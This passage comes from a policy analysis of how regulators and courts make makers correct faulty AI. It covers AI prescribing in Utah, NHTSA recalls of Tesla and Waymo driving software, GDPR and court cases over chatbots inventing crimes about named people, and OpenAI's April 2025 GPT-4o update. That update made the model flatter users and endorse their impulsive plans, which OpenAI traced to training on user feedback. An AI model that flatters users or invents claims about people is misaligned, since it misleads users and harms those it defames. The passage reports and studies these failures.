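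| Stage | What doctors check | Highest error rate consistent with no errors so far (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | About 3%, after 100 patients |
| Up to the 500th patient | Decisions, after the AI has made them | About 0.6%, after 500 patients |
| Later patients | A weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The error rates in the table come from the rule of three and assume one decision per patient and doctors who notice every mistake. They are not limits that Utah has set. An error rate of 0.6% is probably tolerable for acne creams, but would be far too high for a drug that could kill the wrong patient. The number of cases in each stage should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake can do.

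In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, which later monitoring can't do. The FDA is similarly considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitor their products more closely afterwards. Its TEMPO pilot already exempts some digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

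Staged review could also be used after a correction. If Nolla's AI prescribed the wrong cream and the company retrained it, the state could again require doctors to approve the next 100 prescriptions, because the earlier cases would be weak evidence of how the new version performs. Doctors can't approve every medical answer from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But after the chatbot's developer corrected how it handles chest pain, clinicians could review a random sample of those conversations daily for the first few weeks, then weekly if they found no missed emergencies.

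## Driving software: recalls based on what the car did

US vehicle-safety law depends much less on intended use than the FDA's rules do. A car's intended use is obvious, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can start with what the car does on the road. If a car model keeps doing something dangerous, its maker must fix the problem. NHTSA now applies this duty to driving software, and it has opened inquiries into whether updates from Tesla and from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, fixed the faults they were meant to fix.

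### What counts as a defect

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a defect can be in a car's performance as well as in its construction, components or materials. A car can therefore be defective because of how it drives, even if every part works as designed. To force a recall, NHTSA has to show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, deaths or injuries. The maker must then notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge. But makers usually file recalls themselves, often after NHTSA has begun to investigate.

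The Act sets no minimum number of failures. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about pickup truck wheels that broke, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that NHTSA can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. "Significant" means more than a trivial number, and the threshold depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much safety depends on the part. A few steering failures might be enough, while the same number of broken radios would not.

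General Motors blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks. The court ruled that failures still count unless they result from misuse that the maker could not reasonably foresee, so ordinary overloading and poor maintenance are no defence. Under a similar rule, the company behind the photo editor could hardly defend itself by blaming the pupils who used it to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

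### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, which many drivers failed to do. NHTSA spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot had been on, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot was adequate*. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part.

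On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every model it had equipped with Autopilot, a total of 2,031,220 vehicles. Its filing described the defect as controls that might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Autopilot could steer as designed and still be defective, because it let drivers stop paying attention. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla filed the recall without accepting NHTSA's findings.

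Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. According to the company's filing, quoted by Teslarati, the update would make visual alerts more prominent and make Autosteer, the steering function, simpler to switch on and off. It would also add checks on the driver's attention, particularly away from motorways and near traffic lights, and suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed them.

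On 25 April 2024, about four months later, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. It had four reasons:

- It had identified 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update.
- In its own tests with the camera obscured, it could find no difference in when the warnings to the driver began before and after the update, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported.
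- Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, but had not included them in the recall.

The 20 crashes are weak evidence by themselves. Neither they nor the earlier 1,000 come with the distance driven on Autopilot, so nobody can tell from them whether crashes became rarer. The test is better evidence because NHTSA compared the two versions under the same conditions, though it covers only the case where the camera can't see the driver. A more basic problem is that part of the remedy is optional, and the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably also the most likely to turn the new controls off.

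NHTSA had good reason to be interested in the undeclared updates, even though Tesla was presumably making its cars safer. If a maker changes its software every few weeks and declares only some of the changes, a regulator can't tell which change was the remedy or which version to test.

By the end of 2025 the remedy had reached 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a garage visit seldom reach such a high share. If the defect were a faulty airbag, this figure would mean the problem was nearly solved, because a new airbag of a sound design fixes it, but for software it shows only that the cars received the update. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion about the update's effect on drivers.

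### Waymo and the stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around such a bus while children were getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

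Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair.

The recall was still useful by then, even though Waymo owned every car and had no customers to notify. The filing recorded the fault, the remedy and the completion date, so NHTSA could later separate incidents that happened before the remedy from those that happened after it.

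The Austin school district in Texas kept its own count of Waymo cars passing its school buses. None of its bus drivers had reported the cars, but after the Atlanta incident the district checked video from its buses' stop-arm cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

| Date | Event | Illegal passings counted in Austin since August 2025 |
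|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo begins the update and tells the district that software changes are in place | 14 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating its cars | Between 14 and 19 |
| 20 November | The district asks Waymo to stop driving at school-run times | 19 |
| 1 December | Another car passes a bus | 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district repeats its request after a passing on 12 January | 24 |
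| 25 March | Another car passes a bus | At least 25 |

The first three counts come from *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from Austin ISD to Waymo. CBT News reported the December passing, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gave the January total, and Talk1370, a local radio station, reported the one in March.

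The district complained in its letter that five passings had occurred after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Some of the five cars may not have received the update yet, so this doesn't prove that the update failed. However, a delayed update can't explain the passing on 1 December.

The counts also don't show clearly whether the update helped. Until 20 November the district was recording about 1.5 passings a week. Over the next eight weeks it recorded five, less than half that rate, but its schools were probably closed for about three of those weeks. That leaves about one passing per school week, which is still fewer than before, but chance could easily explain the difference. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement", and the district's police disagreed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Both positions were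 defensible because the numbers were so small.

### The same behaviour with a different cause

The passing on 12 January had a different cause from the one Waymo described in its recall. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends improvements, but can't order a recall.

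Whether this was the same defect depends on how the regulator defines it. Waymo's recall described one fault in the software's priorities, and the car might have passed the bus in January even if Waymo had fully repaired that fault. NHTSA had chosen a broader definition. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December, it asked about every case in which a car had passed a bus that was loading or unloading or had its stop arm out. It defined the system to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributed to the driving, which would cover the assistant in Michigan.

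NHTSA's definition makes more sense for a correction duty. A child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the software or the assistant made the mistake, and Waymo is responsible for both. If a company could define the defect by its cause, it could report a successful repair after each incident while its cars kept passing buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, wrote that the December recall had not fully addressed the problem. That criticism is fair if the problem is cars passing buses, but unproven if the problem is the one software fault.

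In the same letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, it can work out a failure rate, which it can't do from the Austin videos alone. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply. If it didn't answer fully, it faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story. The update therefore didn't end the behaviour, but the failure rate could still have fallen a good deal. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, whereas NHTSA's inquiry continued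 for almost a year afterwards, which left much more time for later incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on an anonymous news site, adds that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing. Outsiders can't check the failure rate without that total and the number of encounters. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. As of September the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and by late November NHTSA had not ruled on whether the remedy was adequate.

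### A second recall for freeway driving

Waymo's cars also sometimes drove into freeway construction zones at speed, either because the software failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo filed a recall over this on 2 July 2026 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

That recall didn't end the problem. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles and keeps them off freeways while Waymo works on a lasting repair.

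California could act so quickly because it licenses driverless cars and can restrict how companies use them. The Austin school district, which had no such power, was still asking Waymo in January to stop driving at certain hours. Recall law is good at making a company repair a fault, but a licence gives a regulator a faster way to stop the danger before the repair is made.

### Can a statistical system have a defect?

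A critic might object that a recall after every few incidents treats a statistical system as if it had a broken part. Any large fleet will sometimes make mistakes, and it may still be much safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that the company's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. When the Waymo car passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, so did five other vehicles. Changing the software after each incident is also risky, since the school-bus fault began with an update.

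This would be a strong objection to a rule that no Waymo car may ever pass a school bus, but under recall law a defect in performance can be a failure rate, even if no part is broken. Under the 1975 ruling, courts compare that rate with the rates of similar parts. Waymo estimated in its filing that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, although the cars stopped correctly for many buses. They all ran software that could fail in the same way. A human driver who passes a bus endangers the children at that stop, while a fault in shared software can recur in thousands of cars, and one update can correct it in all of them.

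A good average also doesn't excuse a serious fault in one situation. Waymo's cars could injure fewer pedestrians overall and still be unusually dangerous beside school buses, where the pedestrians are children. Waymo seems to have accepted this, because its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided to recall the cars anyway.

The objection is more persuasive once engineers have removed a known cause. Some failures will probably remain, and another recall after each one would achieve little unless it led to further improvement. NHTSA could instead set a maximum rate of illegal passings per encounter with a stopped bus, and specify how many encounters Waymo needs to show it has met the limit. The recall filing contains no such target, so Waymo and NHTSA can agree on every fact about the incidents and still disagree about whether the remedy worked.

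### What a chatbot provider has and lacks

Five features make the correction duty enforceable for cars. The table compares them with the situation of a US company that runs a chatbot on its own servers.

| Feature | Driving software | Hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A known fleet | Waymo and Tesla know which cars have which software | Yes, the provider knows which model answers each request |
| A countable event | A car either passes a bus with its stop arm out or it doesn't | For some harms only |
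| Mandatory reports | Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA | No general duty |
| One controller of the software | The company can update every car | Yes, though business customers may add instructions or fine-tune the model |
| Power to reopen a correction | NHTSA can open a recall query and seek a new or wider recall | No equivalent for chatbots in general |

The provider therefore already has the technical means to correct its product. In some ways it is better placed to do so than Tesla, which still had more than 23,000 cars without the update after two years. A chatbot company can change the model for all its direct users within hours, though the maker of an open-weight model can't.

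Lawmakers could also require providers to report certain outputs, but they would have to decide which ones. Crashes are an obvious choice for cars. NHTSA opened another inquiry on 28 January 2026 because of a mandatory report that a Waymo car had struck a child near a school (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). But crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus problem, because none of the cars in those incidents hit anyone. NHTSA learned of it from a video, and Austin's cameras supplied much of the later evidence.

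Stop-arm cameras on school buses can record cars that pass illegally, but chatbots have no equivalent. Most conversations are private, and the person harmed may not be the user. The provider's records are often the only good evidence, so a regulator would need the power to demand them. NHTSA made this kind of demand when it asked Waymo for videos, software versions and the number of encounters with school buses.

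The lack of a countable event is harder to remedy. A regulator could define a realistic nude of a real person who hasn't consented, and reviewers would mostly agree on which pictures qualify. Bad medical advice is much harder to count, because whether advice is bad depends on the patient, and doctors may disagree. The regulator also has to count how often the harm could have occurred. For Waymo, that means counting encounters with stopped school buses, and for the photo editor it might mean counting requests to alter a picture of a real person. For a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, someone would first have to identify every conversation where a user needed safe advice, including those where the user never mentioned the most important symptom.

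A power to reopen corrections would be simpler to create, and would probably help most where the harm is easy to count. A company that announced a repair would have to record what it had changed and when. If harmful outputs continued, the regulator could compare their rate before and after that date and order a further correction. X announced its restrictions on Grok before Reuters ran its tests, but US recall law did not require X to file a description of the defect or a completion date that anyone could use to judge the results.

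## False statements about named people and the right to have them corrected

The narrowest correction duty covers one false statement about one person. If a chatbot states that an innocent man went to prison, court records can show that the statement is false without expert judgment. Long before chatbots existed, EU law gave people a right to have false data about them corrected. German courts have used older law on reputation to stop AI companies from repeating false statements, in one case within weeks, but data-protection authorities left two complaints against OpenAI undecided for more than a year and a half.

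### Rights written for records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires a company to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some cases, such as when the company had no legal basis for using the data. The company normally has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

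The right to correction suits a database. If a hospital has the wrong birth date for a patient, a clerk can find the entry, replace the date and check the change. An AI model has no such entry, and methods for editing single facts in a model are still unreliable.

Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), points out that a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up, doesn't reproduce an error in the training data. There may therefore be no false source to delete. Jansen also says that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, a false report that a man was convicted of murder would count, but an obviously fictional story about him probably wouldn't.

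European data-protection authorities concluded in a May 2024 joint report on ChatGPT that warning users about mistakes isn't enough to comply with the accuracy principle. A provider might argue that accuracy matters less because a chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text. The authorities accepted that the purpose of training isn't necessarily to provide accurate facts, but noted that users are likely to believe what ChatGPT writes about people.

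### The complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in Austria on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to questions that included his name, but that would block everything else about him too. OpenAI also didn't disclose where the wrong date had come from.

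OpenAI had taken a similar position in Italy a year earlier. The Italian authority had told it to let people correct false statements or, if that was technically impossible, have them erased. OpenAI offered erasure and said it could not yet make corrections.

The second complaint concerned a much worse mistake. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never faced any criminal charge. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the false story more dangerous because a neighbour could recognise him and believe it.

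noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which it filed in Norway on 20 March, asked the authority to do four things:

- order OpenAI to delete the false output
- order it to "fine-tune" the model so that it produced accurate results about Holmen
- restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and have it inform everyone who had received the output
- consider a fine

The second request names a method as well as a result, which seems unwise because fine-tuning is poorly suited to correcting one fact.

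When Holmen first complained, OpenAI sent what noyb calls a template answer. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that after noyb went public, the company said the mistake came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb accepts that a newer model, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story. But according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb argues the false data may still be inside the model even though the output has changed.

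Neither complaint had led to a published decision when noyb last updated its case logs. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment usually leads, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb objected that the office mainly handles sales and that OpenAI makes decisions about the model in the United States, but both cases went to Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first attempted a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that the birth-date case was not its alone to handle. That case was still pending in December 2025, and Holmen's was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after he filed it, according to noyb's log.

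### Does a model contain personal data?

Data-protection authorities also disagree about what the GDPR lets them order. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and records statistical relations between them, and the authority did not consider the resulting weights to be information about anyone. On this view, Holmen could demand corrections to ChatGPT's output, but not to the model.

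In an opinion requested by Ireland, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position that December, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions. Authorities must judge this case by case. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority might order it to delete the model.

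The Board's test is more convincing, because some models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and it would be odd to say that those models contain none of that text. The test fits Holmen's case less well, because his home town may have been in ChatGPT's training data, but the false murder claim presumably was not. An authority could find that the model contains true data about him and still be unable to point to any false data to correct.

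The dispute over whether model weights contain personal data matters less for false statements, because both sides agree that the GDPR can apply to outputs. It matters most for open-weight models, because if the weights do contain personal data, everyone who downloads them may have duties to the people the data is about, including people they have never heard of.

### German court orders

German courts have avoided this question by asking whether a statement is false and whether the company is responsible for it. Under German law a court can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood even if they weren't at fault.

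In September 2025 a regional court in Hamburg issued such an order against xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence for the claim. The court held xAI responsible because it had presented Grok's posts on its own account. It added that readers would give the posts particular weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

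The fullest judgment so far concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In January 2026 a search for the publisher Verlagshaus24 and the word "scam", which Google's search box suggested, produced a summary linking the publisher to subscription traps. The summary's main source was an article that discussed other companies and didn't mention the publisher. On 28 May the regional court LG München I (2026) banned eight statements about the publisher and seven about a related company.

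Google argued that users know they should check AI summaries against the links. The court replied that users being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse making it. It also noted that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because none of them had made the claim. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google contested the ruling.

Google also argued that it had already solved the problem, since the same search now produced a new summary that warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. That was arguably a better correction than showing no summary. But the court found that the false statements could still return, because Google's algorithms might produce them again and Google hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they did. The court was right not to rely on one changed answer. Such a promise gives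 the company a reason to make the correction last, though it doesn't prove technically that it will.

A third case moved much faster. On 28 August 2026 a doctor learned that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He wrote to Google that day, but it declined to act, and a lawyer's letter didn't help. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen banned three versions of the text, according to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). The court said Google could have used its own AI to check the doctor's objections, and that this would have shown the statements were false.

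That check would take little effort, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone. Chatbots often agree with whoever is correcting them, so a man who really was convicted of a crime might get the conviction removed from the answer by denying it. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is safer.

Courts don't ban every disputed AI summary. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court refused a group of plastic surgeons an injunction over an AI Overview because the summary, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land, a trade publication on search marketing.

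The German orders are strict about the result of a correction but let the company choose the method. The Hamburg and Munich orders threaten a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law allows such fines only if the company was at fault, which makes the orders less strict than the zero tolerance in China's draft rule. A company that took every reasonable precaution might escape a fine if its system repeated a false statement once in a million answers.

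The scope of the orders is harder to determine. The Hamburg and Munich courts tied their bans to particular posts and summaries. German courts usually extend a ban to statements that are the same in substance, so xAI couldn't avoid one by changing a few words. But it is unclear whether a ban on claiming that Campact gets federal money also covers claiming that it gets money from a state government. The person harmed also has to notice any repetition, so the doctor in Aachen may have to keep searching for his own name.

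### Defamation suits in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's right to correction, so people there have mostly sued for defamation. They usually have to prove that the company was at fault, and public figures have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

| Case | Alleged false statement | Outcome | Change required |
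|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host embezzled money from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 | None |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company | Undecided at the end of 2025 | None by then |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 | No technical change made public |
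| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed serious crimes, including sexual assault | Undecided at the end of 2025 | None by then |

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, saw its warnings about errors, and soon established that what it said about Mark Walters was false. Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because the Georgia court ruled that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. The court also found no proof of negligence and no harm to Walters, who had never asked OpenAI for a correction. The Munich court gave less weight to the argument that users know to check, but the summaries in that case carried no visible warning, and the publisher had complained twice.

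Wolf River seems to have a stronger case than Walters, because it says it lost customers who had read Google's summary. But if it wins, it will probably receive money, the usual remedy in American defamation cases. A large award would encourage Google to prevent similar mistakes, but wouldn't require any particular change.

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit alleged that Meta first responded to the false statement about him by stopping its chatbot from answering questions about him, while its voice assistant kept repeating the falsehood. A Meta executive apologised and acknowledged that the fix hadn't dealt with the underlying problem. The settlement made Starbuck an adviser on political bias in Meta's AI, a much broader subject than the false statement.

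### The names ChatGPT would not write

OpenAI had used a similar fix on a larger scale. In late November 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then stop with an error message when it reached the name. Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

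The reason is fairly clear for some of these names. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened in 2023 to sue after ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block within days. It left some of the other names unexplained.

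The filter stopped ChatGPT from writing that Brian Hood had gone to prison, but it also stopped ChatGPT from writing that he was a whistleblower, or writing about anyone else with his name. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Anyone could also make ChatGPT fail to summarise a web page by hiding one of the filtered names in it.

Suppose 100 people share a name, ChatGPT mentions it in 10,000 answers a month, and 1% of those answers are about the man who complained. If 5% of the answers about him contain the false statement, a filter that blocks every answer containing the name would block 10,000 answers a month to stop five false ones, and 9,900 of the blocked answers would be about other people.

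OpenAI had narrower options, as the table shows.

| Fix | The false statement | True statements about the person | Other people with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the name | Stops, except under other spellings or descriptions | Stop too | Blocked too |
| Block only the false claim | Becomes rare | Remain | Mostly unaffected, if the filter can tell people apart |
| Search the web before answering | Becomes less likely | May improve | The system may mix them up |
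| Fine-tune or edit the model | May return after later training | May change | May change |

Blocking a specific claim requires a filter that can interpret the meaning of an answer, which was harder to build in 2024 than it is now. Web search helps in cases like Holmen's, where a model made up crimes he had not committed. But it also creates a risk that a system will combine real information about different people or companies, which caused the Munich and Aachen mistakes.

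### Is it enough to suppress the statement?

One argument for suppressing false statements is that Article 5 of the GDPR requires reasonable steps to have inaccurate data "erased or rectified", so a company that can't correct a statement may be able to comply by removing it. Another is that a false statement harms someone only when it appears in an output. If the Hamburg authority is right that the weights contain no personal data, there is nothing besides the output to correct.

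One precedent is a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that Google could have to remove certain links from the results of a search for a person's name, even if the linked newspaper pages stayed online. Google could still show those links in answer to other searches.

noyb's argument against suppression is that the GDPR also applies to data a company stores without showing it to anyone. A hidden falsehood could reappear if a filter fails, or if a business uses the same model without the filter. And Article 16 promises correction. Schrems did not ask to disappear from ChatGPT. For a politician or a small business owner, vanishing from a service that so many people use to look things up could do more damage than a wrong birth date.

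Both arguments are partly right, but they apply to different kinds of suppression. A filter that stops only the false story about Holmen gives him nearly everything he needs, provided it works in every product that uses the model. Retraining the model to remove a story that nobody can get from it would be hard to justify. Blocking a whole name, however, suppresses true information and affects people who share the name and never complained. The 2014 ruling doesn't support name blocks, since Google removed particular links and left the other results in place. A name block is reasonable for a few days while the company builds something better, or for longer if the person asks for it and few others share the name.

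Proving that a narrow filter works is easier here than for most harmful outputs. A tester can ask about Holmen in thousands of ways, and software can check most of the answers because it only has to look for a claim that he killed someone. The company can't rely on monitoring real use instead, since perhaps a few dozen people a year ask a chatbot about a man with no public role. The tester should also ask for true facts about him and about other people with his name, so that the company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss them.

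## GPT-4o: a rollback by its maker and claims for defective products

A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users is harder to correct than one that invents a murder conviction, because each answer may look harmless and many people enjoy the flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without being ordered to. Families of people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have since argued in court that GPT-4o was a defective product even without that update.

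### What went wrong with the update

OpenAI published two accounts. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and newer data. One change added a reward during training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

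Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate the answers. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

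The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it and the company tracked their ratings and habits. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

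The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and a larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with each request |
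| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished for free users overnight, with paying users due later that day |

The last entry comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, and the rollback took about 24 hours of that because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. That is far quicker than the three months in China's draft rule or the 15 working days in the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI's case was easy because the fault came with one recent update.

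OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. It would test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B test results were good. It would also give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

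These process changes are sensible, but they don't show how well the correction worked. Neither account gives the share of answers that were sycophantic before the update, while it was live or after the rollback, so outsiders can't tell how sycophantic the restored version still was.

### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, pointed out that there was no notice period. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for paying users. By 12 August it was on their menu again, and Altman said the company would give plenty of notice before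 any future removal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. Some business customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The January notice did not affect developers who used the model through the programming interface. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. It also said it had used feedback from users who liked GPT-4o to improve the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

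When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, it cited low use and better replacements rather than safety. Still, the dispute shows how people might react if a regulator ordered a company to remove a behaviour. The users who wanted GPT-4o back liked its warmth, and the families suing OpenAI say its imitation of human warmth made people dependent on it.

These users' objections don't show that the model was safe, since someone who depends on a chatbot may be a poor judge of whether it is harming them. But a regulator could avoid part of the conflict by defining the defect narrowly. It could test whether the model encourages users to stop taking necessary medicine or act on a delusion, and let the company decide how friendly the model sounds. Suddenly removing a model can distress people who rely on it, so it makes sense to require some notice unless the danger is urgent.

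### How a chatbot can count as a defective product

US product liability is mostly state law. A company can owe compensation if a defective design or a missing warning injures someone, and under strict liability the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

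Intended purpose matters less here than under the FDA's rules, because the company also has to consider foreseeable uses it never advertised. A company that sells a chatbot for homework can foresee that some teenagers will tell the chatbot they are unhappy.

It is less certain that a chatbot is a product. Product law developed around physical goods, and American courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas in books or films. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's review, explains that defendants often describe a chatbot's answers as speech, while plaintiffs focus on the system's design, such as its safeguards, default settings and marketing. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, courts have begun to ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, without deciding whether all software is a product.

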